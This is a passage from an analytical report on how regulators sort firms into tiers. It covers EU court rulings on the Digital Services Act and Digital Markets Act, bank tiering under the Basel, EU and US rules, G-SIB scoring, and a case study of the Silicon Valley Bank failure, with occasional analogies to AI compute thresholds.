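Amazon also invoked fundamental rights, which had led to strict review in the data retention case. The judges accepted that the duty to offer recommendations without profiling interfered with its freedom of expression (paragraph 168), and that the duties to disclose data interfered with its right to confidentiality (paragraph 184). They still upheld the duties, because commercial speech gets less protection than political speech and the Act limits what platforms have to disclose. A developer who argues that the burden of an AI tier violates the company's own rights, rather than its users' privacy, would probably get a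 similar answer.

Amazon and the Commission have both appealed (C-40/26 P and C-47/26 P). The Commission won the case but objects that the judges let Amazon attack provisions of the Act at all, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). A company challenging a decision about itself can also attack the law behind it, but only the parts with a direct legal connection to the decision. If the Commission wins its appeal, firms may have to wait until it enforces a specific duty before they can contest that duty.

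In October 2026 the General Court also dismissed a challenge by Stripchat, a pornography site (T-134/24). The Commission had already removed Stripchat from the top tier, but the judges held that the company still had an interest in a ruling. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard among the company's objections. Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act* that the Zalando and Amazon appeals were still pending that month, as were challenges by three other pornography sites. He also notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to the top tier as a search engine in August 2026. The 45 million line is therefore already a kind of AI threshold, though it is based on users rather than capabilities.

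### ByteDance and the presumption a firm can rebut

The Digital Markets Act, which is meant to keep markets open around the largest digital firms, uses the design that Amazon asked for. It presumes that a company that meets three conditions is a "gatekeeper". First, the company must offer the same service in at least three member states and have had either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. Second, the service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Third, it must have reached those user numbers in each of the last three years. The company can try to rebut the presumption with arguments that "manifestly call into question" whether it is a gatekeeper. The EU AI Act also attaches a rebuttable presumption to training compute.

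ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, met the conditions for being presumed a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act and tried to rebut the presumption. It argued that its market value came mainly from its business in China, and that TikTok was a newcomer challenging Meta and Google, whose apps TikTok's users also used. In July 2024 the General Court rejected the challenge (T-1077/23). The judges thought that the company's high value and TikTok's many EU users showed that it had the means to make money from them. TikTok had also kept growing after Meta and Google launched competing video services, and had quickly reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram in the EU.

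The case is most useful for the standard of proof. ByteDance argued that raising doubts about the presumption should be enough to make the Commission open a full market investigation. The General Court required arguments that show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong (paragraphs 70 and 71). ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P), and in October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, whose advice does not bind the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the parts of the appeal that the Court had asked him to address. He said the arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". But he added that the Commission must investigate if a company meets that standard, although the Act says only that it "may".

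Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, objects that this reverses ordinary competition law, where the authority has to prove its case and a company can bring new evidence even in court. Under the opinion, a company has to submit all its rebuttal material with its first notification. Schrepel attributes this to the Act itself, not to a mistake by Biondi. I think the early deadline is the more troubling part for firms, because they must prepare their whole defence before seeing any of the Commission's reasoning.

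Some companies have succeeded, though. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways even though they met the thresholds. It reached the same conclusion about Apple's iMessage in February 2024, after an investigation. The Commission can also designate a service that is below the user threshold, as it did with Apple's iPad operating system in April 2024.

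### When the indicator depends on everyone else

Landesbank Baden-Württemberg (LBBW), a commercial bank separate from L-Bank, did persuade EU judges to annul a decision. Its case was about a sliding scale and not a fixed line. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency responsible for failing banks in the euro area, collected yearly contributions from banks for a common fund. Larger banks paid more, and a multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5 adjusted each bill for risk. In simplified form,

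contribution of bank i = T × (Bᵢ × Rᵢ) / Σ (Bⱼ × Rⱼ),

where T is the amount that the Board wants to raise that year, B measures a bank's size by its liabilities, leaving out its own funds and insured deposits, R is the risk multiplier, and the sum runs over all banks. The multiplier is relative too. For each risk indicator, the Board sorted the banks from lowest to highest and divided them into groups with equal numbers of banks, called bins. A bank's score depended on its bin.

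Suppose there are four banks of equal size, T is €40 million, and the multipliers from safest to riskiest are 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, which add up to 4.5. The third-safest bank pays €40 million × 1.2 / 4.5, or about €10.7 million. If the riskiest bank then becomes safer than the third, the third moves to last place and pays €13.3 million, a quarter more, although nothing about it has changed.

The Board could not fully explain that increase without revealing the other banks' figures, which are business secrets. LBBW received its bill for 2017 with too little information to check it. In September 2020 the General Court annulled the Board's decision as far as it concerned LBBW (T-411/17). It also held that parts of the EU regulation containing the formula were unlawful, because they made the calculation opaque by design.

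The Court of Justice took a more moderate view in July 2021 (C-584/20 P and C-621/20 P). It held that the duty to give reasons must be balanced against business secrecy, so a regulator may use a relative formula without disclosing competitors' data. But the Board must disclose as much as it can in anonymous form, including the bin boundaries, so that a bank can see how its own position was worked out. The Board hadn't done that in 2017, so the Court also annulled its decision and gave the Board up to six months to replace it.

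Even if a bank knows the boundaries between bins, it can check only which bin it belongs in based on its own figures. It can't tell whether a competitor's wrong figure put the bank in a higher bin, so it has to trust the Board to check the data. AI developers would have the same problem if a regulator put them in tiers by ranking their models against each other and their rivals' test results were confidential.

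### How far the courts let a threshold go

The three fixed-line rules differ mainly in how a firm can change tier.

| Rule | Line | Way out for a firm above it | Way in for a firm below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB supervision | €30 billion in assets | Proof that national supervision would work better | The ECB decides to take over |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | Staying below the line for a year | None |
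| Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, plus users | Compelling arguments against the presumption | The Commission investigates and designates |

The General Court upheld the Digital Services Act, which has no exemption for a firm that proves itself harmless, so EU law apparently allows such an exemption but doesn't require one. The pending appeals could change that. For now, the judges ask whether firms above the threshold, as a group, may cause the risk the law addresses. Saltworks, the warehouse with 500 tonnes of table salt, would probably lose a challenge to its threshold. Large chemical warehouses can plainly be dangerous, and a court would be unlikely to strike down the threshold because one of them stores salt. The owner's best hope would be an exemption in the law itself, and after L-Bank he would have to show more than that lighter rules would be good enough.

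The regulator still has to give reasons, but a fixed line makes this easy. It can state the number, how it counted, and why the firm's objections failed. In L-Bank's case, the judges even allowed the ECB to rely on the explanations of its internal review board (paragraphs 93 to 96). A tier that depends more on judgment or on comparisons between firms requires more explanation and gives firms more grounds for a challenge.

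None of these firms argued that a once-sensible threshold had become outdated. Such a challenge is difficult because EU judges normally assess a law on what the legislature knew when adopting it. But in *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), a case about mad cow disease, the Court of Justice said that the EU institutions must amend their rules when new information changes the perception of a risk or shows that milder measures can contain it. A developer above an outdated compute threshold could cite that judgment, but would still have to show a manifest error.

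## How bank regulators sort banks into tiers

The €30 billion threshold that L-Bank challenged in court is one of many in bank regulation. The Basel Committee's standards, known as the Basel Framework, cover capital (the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses) and liquidity (cash, and assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash). The Committee writes them for banks that operate internationally, so each country has to decide how much of them to apply to its other banks. Most of the thresholds deal with this problem.

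### Three ways to adapt the rules

A regulator can sort banks into categories and give each category its own rules, or keep one set of rules and write exceptions into individual standards. Under the second approach, a bank that trades few securities might calculate its market risk (the risk of losses on them) by a simplified method and follow every other rule in full. *Proportionality in banking regulation* (Castro Carvalho, Hohl and colleagues, 2017) compared six jurisdictions. Brazil and Switzerland had five categories each and Japan had two, while the EU, Hong Kong and the United States mostly adjusted individual standards. Many countries mix the two approaches, and the United States has relied much more on categories since 2019.

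A category attaches many duties to one threshold, so total burden, B(x), rises there in one large step. Exceptions to individual standards usually have their own thresholds, so the steps are smaller, but a bank has more of them to track.

The third approach is to change the rules for every bank in the country. Zamil, of the Bank for International Settlements, describes how 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee adapted its rules. Those still using the older Basel I or Basel II standards overwhelmingly made the same changes for all their banks. They commonly dropped the capital requirement for market risk and raised the minimum capital ratio from 8% to between 9% and 15%. A country that does this has no tiers and therefore no cliffs, but the approach makes sense only if its banks are similar.

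The World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) reports on a survey of 90 jurisdictions. More than 80% adapted the Basel standards for at least some institutions, and about half of those used tiers. Of the jurisdictions with tiers, 89% considered a bank's systemic relevance, 87% its complexity or risk profile, and 71% the supervisor's judgment, so most must have combined several criteria.

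### Conservative and simple

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision advises that simplified regimes should be "both conservative and simple to understand and implement". Simple rules are less sensitive to risk, so they need an extra margin to compensate. The Committee wants simplification to reflect local conditions and the supervisor's capacity without weakening the standards. It also cautions that rules suited to a country with only simple banks may not suit small banks in a complex financial market.

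This guidance is voluntary, and the Committee has said it won't use it to assess countries. Zamil found that several countries exempted banks from one part of a standard and tightened another. But in the 2021 survey, over 85% of the jurisdictions that adapted the standards used a limited or simplified version of some of them, and only 43% used a more conservative version of any. Many countries seem to have simplified the standards without adding the extra margin.

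### Two EU classes

Total assets are only one of the ways a euro-area bank can come under direct ECB supervision. Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* lists five, any one of which is enough:

- The bank has more than €30 billion in assets.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion.
- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.
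- It has subsidiaries in more than one participating country, and its cross-border assets or liabilities exceed 20% of the total.
- It has requested or received direct funding from one of the euro area's rescue funds.

The criteria based on the national economy matter most in small countries. Where GDP is €60 billion, a bank becomes significant at €12 billion in assets. ECB (2025) statistics show that 16 of 111 significant banks had less than €30 billion in assets in the third quarter of 2025. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* for that year records that the Lithuanian bank Artea no longer qualified for the top tier as one of its country's three most significant banks. The ECB kept it there by using its power to take over the supervision of smaller banks.

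The ECB (2018) illustrated the opposite case, the exception that L-Bank failed to obtain, with a bank that meets a criterion but is so small that the national authority is better placed to supervise it. One of the three largest banks in a very small country might fit this description.

Crossing this line changes who supervises a bank, but not which EU capital rules apply to it. Belonging to a separate class, the "small and non-complex institution", changes what a bank has to report. The European Union created this class in a 2019 regulation, explaining that it needed criteria besides size because size alone doesn't determine a bank's risk. Better Regulation, a legal information service, reproduces the main criteria. A bank's assets must have averaged no more than €5 billion over four years, and its trading business must be small. Derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else,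 such as an interest rate) that it holds for trading must not exceed 2% of its total on- and off-balance-sheet assets. It must also have light duties, or none, to plan for its own failure.

A bank has to meet all of these conditions to get the lighter treatment, but only one of the five criteria to come under direct ECB supervision. Both designs favour caution, because a bank that looks safe on most measures and risky on one gets the heavier treatment. The drawback is that more banks are supervised more heavily than they need to be.

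Being classed as small mainly reduces a bank's paperwork. *Simple, resilient and proportional* (Beissinger, Coelho and Zamil, 2026), a Financial Stability Institute study of six small-bank regimes, found that the EU simplifies reporting and public disclosure for small banks but applies broadly similar capital, leverage and liquidity requirements to all banks.

### The four US categories

US regulators put banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) sets out the boundaries between them, which date from 2019. The table also shows two of the main duties under the 2019 rules. The Federal Reserve's stress test estimates a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, and the liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

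| Category | Which banks | Stress test | Liquidity coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | US G-SIBs | Every year | Full |
| II | Assets of $700 billion, or cross-border activity of $75 billion | Every year | Full |
| III | Assets of $250 billion, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Every year | Full, or 85% if wholesale funding is below $75 billion |
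| IV | All others with assets of $100 billion | Every two years | None, or 70% if wholesale funding is at least $50 billion |

Cross-border activity means claims on foreigners and debts to them. Short-term wholesale funding is money a bank borrows for short periods from financial firms and large investors, and the rule gives more weight to money that could be withdrawn quickly. Nonbank assets are those held by parts of the group that aren't banks, such as securities dealers. Off-balance-sheet exposure includes loans the bank has promised but not yet paid out.

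Category I contains eight banks, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. A bank's category also determines how it calculates capital. In March 2026 the US agencies proposed a new, more detailed method that would be mandatory only for Categories I and II (Debevoise, 2026). A Federal Reserve (2026) fact sheet describes a separate change for Categories III and IV, meant to better reflect how much loss those banks can absorb.

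Lakeside, an invented bank, illustrates how the added indicators work. It has $160 billion in assets, $72 billion in cross-border activity, $40 billion in short-term wholesale funding, $15 billion in nonbank assets and $50 billion in off-balance-sheet exposure. Every figure except total assets is below $75 billion, so Lakeside is in Category IV. Regulators stress-test it every two years and don't require it to meet a liquidity coverage ratio.

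Lakeside then accepts another $4 billion in deposits from foreign clients. Its assets grow by 2.5%, but its cross-border activity reaches $76 billion, which moves it straight to Category II, skipping Category III. It must now meet the full liquidity coverage ratio and undergo a stress test every year. A domestic bank with $600 billion in assets, almost four times Lakeside's total, stays in Category III. Northern Trust, a real bank in Chicago of roughly Lakeside's size, has been in Category II because of its cross-border activity.

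Regulators count foreign business because authorities in several countries would have to cooperate if the bank failed. Most of the other indicators also measure how much damage a failure would do. Wholesale funding partly measures how likely a failure is, since a bank that relies on it can run out of money quickly. But two banks with matching indicators get the same category even if one has riskier loans.

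### How the G-SIB score works

Category I depends on a score that the Basel Committee designed for the world's largest banks. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* says explicitly that the score should measure the impact of a bank's failure and not its likelihood. It covers five groups of indicators, each worth 20%. For each indicator, a bank divides its own amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000, which gives a result in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 for size. The bank combines the indicators within each group and then averages the five groups:

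score = (size + cross-border + interconnectedness + substitutability + complexity) / 5.

Suppose a European bank has exposures of €1,123 billion. The sample's total exposures at the end of 2024 were €112,282 billion, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. The bank has about 1% of that total, so it scores 100 for size.

| Group | Indicators | Score (basis points) |
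|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 100 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreigners and debts to them | 175 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from financial firms, securities issued | 120 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting, trading volume | 60 |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | 205 |
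| Average | | 132 |

The cut-off is 130, so this bank is a G-SIB even though it scores only 100 for size. Because the scores are averaged, a low score for substitutability can offset a high one for complexity, whereas in the US system one high figure is enough to put a bank in a higher category.

A G-SIB must hold extra common equity, the most loss-absorbing kind of capital, measured as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted to count riskier ones more heavily). The extra requirement is 1% for scores from 130 to 229 and rises by half a percentage point for each additional 100 points, up to 2.5%. The next band, from 530 to 629, carries a 3.5% requirement and is mainly a deterrent. No bank is in it, and if one outgrew it, the Committee would add higher bands so that the requirement keeps rising with a bank's importance.

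The list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, published in November 2026 has 29 banks. JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth band, with five banks in the third, seven in the second and 16 in the first, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. BNP Paribas moved up a band and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one, mainly because of the complexity indicators. G-SIBs must also hold additional capital or long-term debt that can absorb losses if they fail. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) adds stricter expectations for risk governance and internal controls.

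Supervisors can override the score, but the Committee expects this to be rare. They cannot base an override on how likely the bank is to fail or how well its home country is prepared for a failure. A home supervisor needs stronger reasons to seek a lower requirement for its own bank than a higher one, while foreign authorities need stronger reasons to seek a higher requirement than a lower one.

Like the contributions in the LBBW case, a bank's score changes when other banks change. If the sample totals grew by 3% and the invented bank did not grow, its score would drop from 132 to 128 and it would leave the list. More worryingly, if every bank doubled in size, no score would change, although the damage from any one failure could be much greater.

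The United States uses a second method that avoids this. A US bank first calculates its score in the way described above. If it reaches 130, it also calculates a "method 2" score, which multiplies its amounts for size, interconnectedness, complexity and cross-border activity by fixed coefficients. Other banks no longer affect the result. Method 2 also replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, calculated as

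350 × (weighted short-term wholesale funding / risk-weighted assets).

Under method 2, a bank with $100 billion of short-term wholesale funding and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets gets 70 points for that funding. A bank must meet the higher of its surcharges under the international method and method 2. For example, a bank that scored 300 under the international method and 620 under method 2 would have surcharges of 1.5% and 3%, so the 3% would apply. On $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $15 billion more capital than the international method alone would require.

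With fixed coefficients, inflation and economic growth can raise a bank's score. The sample's total exposures, measured in euros, grew by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024. A bank that grew at that pace would have kept the same international size score, but the size part of a score with a fixed coefficient would have risen by 69%. Only some of that growth was extra risk. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal would adjust the coefficients for inflation and economic growth.

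### What small banks get and what they give

Regulators require less calculation and reporting from small banks. Beissinger and colleagues found that size was the only eligibility criterion shared by all six regimes they compared, and that the thresholds varied widely.

| Jurisdiction | What small banks are spared | What still applies or replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Risk-based capital ratios | A leverage ratio higher than Basel's |
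| Switzerland | Risk-based capital ratios | A leverage ratio higher than Basel's, calculated differently from the US one |
| China | Capital buffers and capital for market risk | A higher minimum for common equity than Basel's |
| United Kingdom (from January 2027) | Several separate buffers, and full market-risk calculations if the bank trades little | A single buffer and risk-based ratios |
| European Union | Full reporting and disclosure | Broadly the same capital, leverage and liquidity rules as larger banks |
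| Brazil | Some public disclosure and a few parts of the capital calculation | Largely unchanged reporting to supervisors |

The first three regimes remove substantial parts of the capital calculation and require a higher ratio in return, as the Basel Committee recommends. The other three keep most of the ordinary requirements. Liquidity fits this pattern less well, since two of the six jurisdictions exempt small banks from all numerical liquidity requirements.

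Some US banks can meet a simple leverage ratio instead of the ordinary risk-weighted capital rules. A leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, with no adjustment for risk. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in assets: $500 million in mortgages, $300 million in business loans and $200 million in government bonds. Under the ordinary rules, regulators might count the mortgages at 50%, the business loans at 100% and the bonds at zero, which gives risk-weighted assets of $550 million. To count as "well capitalised", the bank needs total capital of 10% of that, or $55 million. Under the simple regime it needs more than 8% of total assets, or $80 million. The bank holds $25 million more capital but no longer has to calculate risk weights.

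The simple ratio is the stricter one only while the bank's assets are fairly safe. It requires more capital as long as

8% × total assets > 10% × risk-weighted assets,

which means as long as risk-weighted assets are below 80% of total assets. If the bank sold its bonds and replaced both them and its mortgages with business loans, the ordinary rules would require $100 million and the simple ratio would still require $80 million. (Loan-loss reserves and some debt can count towards the 10%, so the true break-even point is somewhat higher.)

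Until July 2026 the US requirement was 9%, which put the break-even point at 90%. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) cut it to 8%, the lowest level Congress allows, because the agencies wanted more banks to use the regime. In mid-2025, 84% of banks with less than $10 billion in assets qualified, but only 48% of those had opted in. The cut raised the eligible share to about 95%. A bank that stops meeting the conditions now has four quarters to recover instead of two, but it can't use this grace period for more than eight quarters in five years.

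Eligibility limits cover some of the risks that the simple ratio misses. A promise to lend adds risk without adding to a bank's total assets, so a US bank using the ratio can't have off-balance-sheet exposures above 25% of its assets. Its trading assets and liabilities can't exceed 5% of its assets. Beissinger and colleagues recommend pairing exemptions with limits on the risks they leave uncovered. For instance, a regulator that exempts small banks from the capital requirement for market risk should limit how much they can trade.

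So far the exchange seems to have worked reasonably well in the United States. Banks using the simple ratio had a median leverage ratio of 11.9% in mid-2025, well above the requirement. Pappas, Petropoulou and Ongena (2026), in *Regulatory Simplification and Bank Lending*, found that the banks that reduced their spare capital after joining were the ones whose lending grew. Defaults and losses stayed low, and the extra risk was confined to loans with a government guarantee. But this evidence is about the old 9% requirement, and many of these banks had capital to spare.

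Marsh (2025), in *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?*, compared a simple $10 billion asset threshold for community banks with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's more detailed definition, which also considers where a bank operates and what it does. The two definitions differed by about 2,000 banks in the 1980s, but the gap has shrunk to 204. Marsh concludes that simple asset thresholds may be the best compromise, since detailed definitions cost more to apply.

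The comparison shows that the line identifies small, traditional banks almost as well as the longer definition does, but not that those banks are safe. Marsh points out that small banks may fail more often than large ones because they tend to lend in one region or to one industry. Many failed in the oil-producing states of the American Southwest in the 1980s, when oil prices collapsed.

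## When a tier misses the risk: Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, was in the lowest of the four US categories for large banks when regulators closed it on 10 March 2023. At the time, it was the second-largest bank failure in American history. The government considered the danger to other banks so serious that it protected all of SVB's depositors, including those with money above the insurance limit. SVB's category was meant for the large banks whose failure would do the least damage, so this is a clear case of under-inclusion.

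In 2020 and 2021 investors poured money into start-ups, which deposited much of it at SVB. The bank's assets tripled in two years, and it put a large share of the new money into long-term securities, mostly bonds, while interest rates were very low. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank's managers emphasised growth without adding the controls that growth required. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero to more than 4.5% in a year. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% is worth about $80 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4%.

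A bank can avoid that loss by holding its bonds to maturity, but only if its depositors leave their money in place. At SVB, 94% of deposits were above the $250,000 limit and therefore uninsured, as Once (2026) reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. Uninsured depositors who hear of trouble have good reason to withdraw their money before others do. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and tried to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more for the following morning.

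### The tier SVB was in, and the duties that came with it

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, imposed "enhanced" standards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (EGRRCPA) raised that threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed used this power in its 2019 tailoring rule, which created the four categories.

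| End of year | SVB's assets | Tier under the actual rules | Tier under the earlier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $57 billion | None | Enhanced standards |
| 2019 | $71 billion | None | Enhanced standards |
| 2020 | $116 billion | None, because the four-quarter average was below $100 billion | Enhanced standards, plus the strictest capital and liquidity rules after a transition |
| 2021 | $211 billion | Category IV | The same |
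| 2022 | $212 billion | Category IV | The same |

SVB joined Category IV in 2021, but the category's requirements did not take effect immediately. The Federal Reserve compared the dates when they applied to SVB with the dates it would have faced without the 2018 and 2019 changes.

| Duty | Actual rules | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests run by the company | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
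| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020 |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Quarterly, from July 2022 | Monthly |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 70%, from October 2023 | Full |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Left out of capital | Deducted from capital |
| Plan for winding up the whole group | None | From July 2019 |

The Fed never stress-tested SVB under the enhanced standards. The liquidity coverage ratio was due to apply to SVB only because its short-term wholesale funding had passed $50 billion in December 2022, and the bank failed almost seven months before the requirement would have taken effect.

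### What the Fed's review of April 2023 found

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned a review that Fed staff finished within weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* lists four causes. The first three were that SVB's managers and directors failed to manage their risks, that supervisors underestimated the bank's weaknesses, and that supervisors did too little about the weaknesses they found. The fourth was the Fed's own tailoring approach. The staff warned in the *Preface* (2023) that they had worked quickly and with the benefit of hindsight.

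The most useful evidence on the fourth cause is the staff's estimate of how SVB would have fared under the earlier rules. Its full liquidity coverage ratio would have been about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, against a required 100%. To comply in February, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in easily sold assets. Under the 70% version, it would have passed every month from March 2022 onwards, with a ratio of 102% or 103%, so bringing that requirement forward would have changed little.

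Even meeting the full ratio would not have covered the run. A shortfall of $14 billion at a ratio of 83% implies assumed net outflows of roughly $80 billion over 30 days. SVB's customers tried to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. SVB would also have met another of the earlier liquidity rules, the net stable funding ratio, which compares a bank's assets with its long-lasting funding over a year.

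The results for capital are similar. Deducting unrealised losses on the bonds that SVB had available for sale would have reduced its common equity by $1.9 billion, from 12.1% to 10.4% of risk-weighted assets, still well above the 7% that a bank needed to pay dividends freely. Most of SVB's bonds were classed as held to maturity and had lost about $15 billion in value. Neither the old rules nor the new ones counted these losses, which exceeded the bank's entire common equity of $13.7 billion.

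The earlier rules would have covered SVB partly by luck. The full liquidity ratio and the stricter capital rules applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB never reached the asset threshold but passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020, although foreign exposure had little to do with its failure. The Fed's staff also noted that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid those rules, or might have held more capital and liquid assets because of them.

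Because of that uncertainty, the review's conclusion is cautious. Stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to the review as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Monthly liquidity tests and a company-run stress test designed around SVB's weaknesses might have exposed the danger sooner. The Fed's standard stress test probably wouldn't have, because its scenarios in those years assumed a recession with low or falling interest rates.

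### The case that supervisors had what they needed

Many people think SVB's tier mattered much less than what supervisors did with the information they already had. The Federal Reserve records that examiners opened a finding on SVB's liquidity risk management in November 2021 and marked it as requiring immediate attention. McMurray reports in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* that one San Francisco Fed employee had found weaknesses in every area the 2021 liquidity review examined. From July 2022 SVB also had to run its own liquidity stress tests, which it failed because it held too few liquid assets.

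Interest-rate risk was visible too. SVB's published accounts showed the losses on its bonds, and the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits for this risk since 2017. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) reports that supervisors cited 54 matters for SVB to fix but never ordered it to change its securities holdings. They could have done so under existing rules.

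In May 2023 a witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that good supervision concentrates on the material risks that could make a bank fail. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* attributes SVB's losses to inflation and the Fed's interest-rate rises, and disputes that the 2018 law was a cause. But higher rates reduced the value of bonds at every US bank, and few failed. Higher rates help explain when SVB collapsed, but it was so exposed because of its particular mix of bonds and depositors.

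Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, commissioned a new review from an outside firm, Starling. In September 2026 she announced its first findings, that staff knew or should have known of SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022 and that tailoring had not caused the delays in acting. Examiners thought it was safer for them personally to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Starling's second interim review found that staff had taken substantial action but had not fixed the problems. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), the second review attributed the failure to divided authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks.

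Both reviews have weaknesses as evidence. In the first, the Fed assessed itself. For the second, American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports doubts about Starling's independence, and the Fed did not release the full report when Bowman announced the initial findings. Campbell's (2026) *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* describes that announcement as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so the announcement added little new evidence.

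Bowman's statement is about why supervisors were slow, while the 2023 estimates are about how much liquidity and capital the rules required. Tailoring could therefore have left SVB with less protection even if it didn't delay any examiner. On present evidence, the supervisors' failure to act seems the more important cause, because the earlier rules would not have counted most of the bond losses or required enough liquidity to cover most of the run.

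### What the indicators left out

None of the 2019 indicators measures uninsured deposits, or how many depositors are in the same industry and likely to leave together. SVB and a bank with $212 billion of insured household savings could have been in the same category. The indicators also don't measure growth, although a bank that triples in two years is likely to grow faster than its risk management. SVB's total assets never reached $250 billion, so a size threshold could have caught it only if set low enough to catch many safer banks too.

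### Why delays hurt most when growth is fast

Regulators give banks time to comply because new duties require staff and computer systems. The delay matters more the faster a bank grows. Suppose a duty begins one year after a bank's four-quarter average assets reach $100 billion. A bank growing at 5% a year will have about $107 billion when the duty begins. A bank growing at SVB's pace in 2020 and 2021, about 72% a year, will already have $121 billion when its average reaches the threshold and $209 billion when the duty begins.

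The delays at SVB did harm, though the amount is hard to measure. The bank's internal liquidity tests became compulsory only after interest rates had begun to rise, and they then revealed a shortfall. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been running the tests monthly well before most of the new deposits arrived, though an earlier warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

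### Lighter rules and lighter supervision

A bank's tier can also affect how closely examiners look at it. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that SVB received fewer examination resources because it was in the lowest tailoring group when the Fed allocated examiners. Fewer examiners have less time to follow up on the problems they find, an effect that a shortfall in a ratio can't show. A few months earlier, senior officials had reviewed the Fed's 2021 report on risks to the system, which didn't list interest-rate or liquidity risk among the top ones. The omission weakens the claim that everyone could see SVB's problem, and suggests that more examiners alone might not have been enough.

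Barr went further and argued that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and made examiners less assertive. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls such conclusions the review's most interesting but also its most "nebulous", and doubts that anyone could disprove them. The objection is fair for a claim about culture, which rests on what staff remember. The allocation of examiners is much firmer evidence, because the Fed decided it by tier and recorded the decision.

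### Is tailoring deregulation by another name?

A letter to Bowman published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) argues that the Fed's own review of SVB confirmed the impact of one official's effort to change its supervisory culture. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, described the Starling findings as an attempt to rewrite history and clear the way for more deregulation. The word "tailoring" suggests that some duties should become heavier and others lighter, depending on risk, but for a bank like SVB, every duty in the comparison above became lighter, came later or disappeared.

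Bowman (2026) replied to this kind of criticism in testimony to Congress in June. She said tailoring keeps small banks from being held to standards meant for the largest ones. She added that many past findings had concerned procedures or paperwork, which distracted examiners and bankers from material financial risks. SVB's record gives her some support, since its open findings included the governance of lending procedures and the detail of its loan ratings.

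Her argument works better for community banks than for Category IV banks. A local bank with $2 billion in assets gains little from rules written for JPMorgan Chase, but SVB had $212 billion and the government rescued its uninsured depositors. Focusing on material risks also justifies adding indicators such as uninsured deposits, and tailoring could add them without making the rules heavier for every bank.

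### The rules in late 2026

The 2019 category boundaries are still in force, and their indicators don't include growth or uninsured deposits. In 2023 regulators proposed that all banks with more than $100 billion in assets include unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds when calculating their capital, but they never adopted the proposal. The capital proposals of March 2026 were still not final at the end of November, when Bowman said the Fed expected to finish them shortly.

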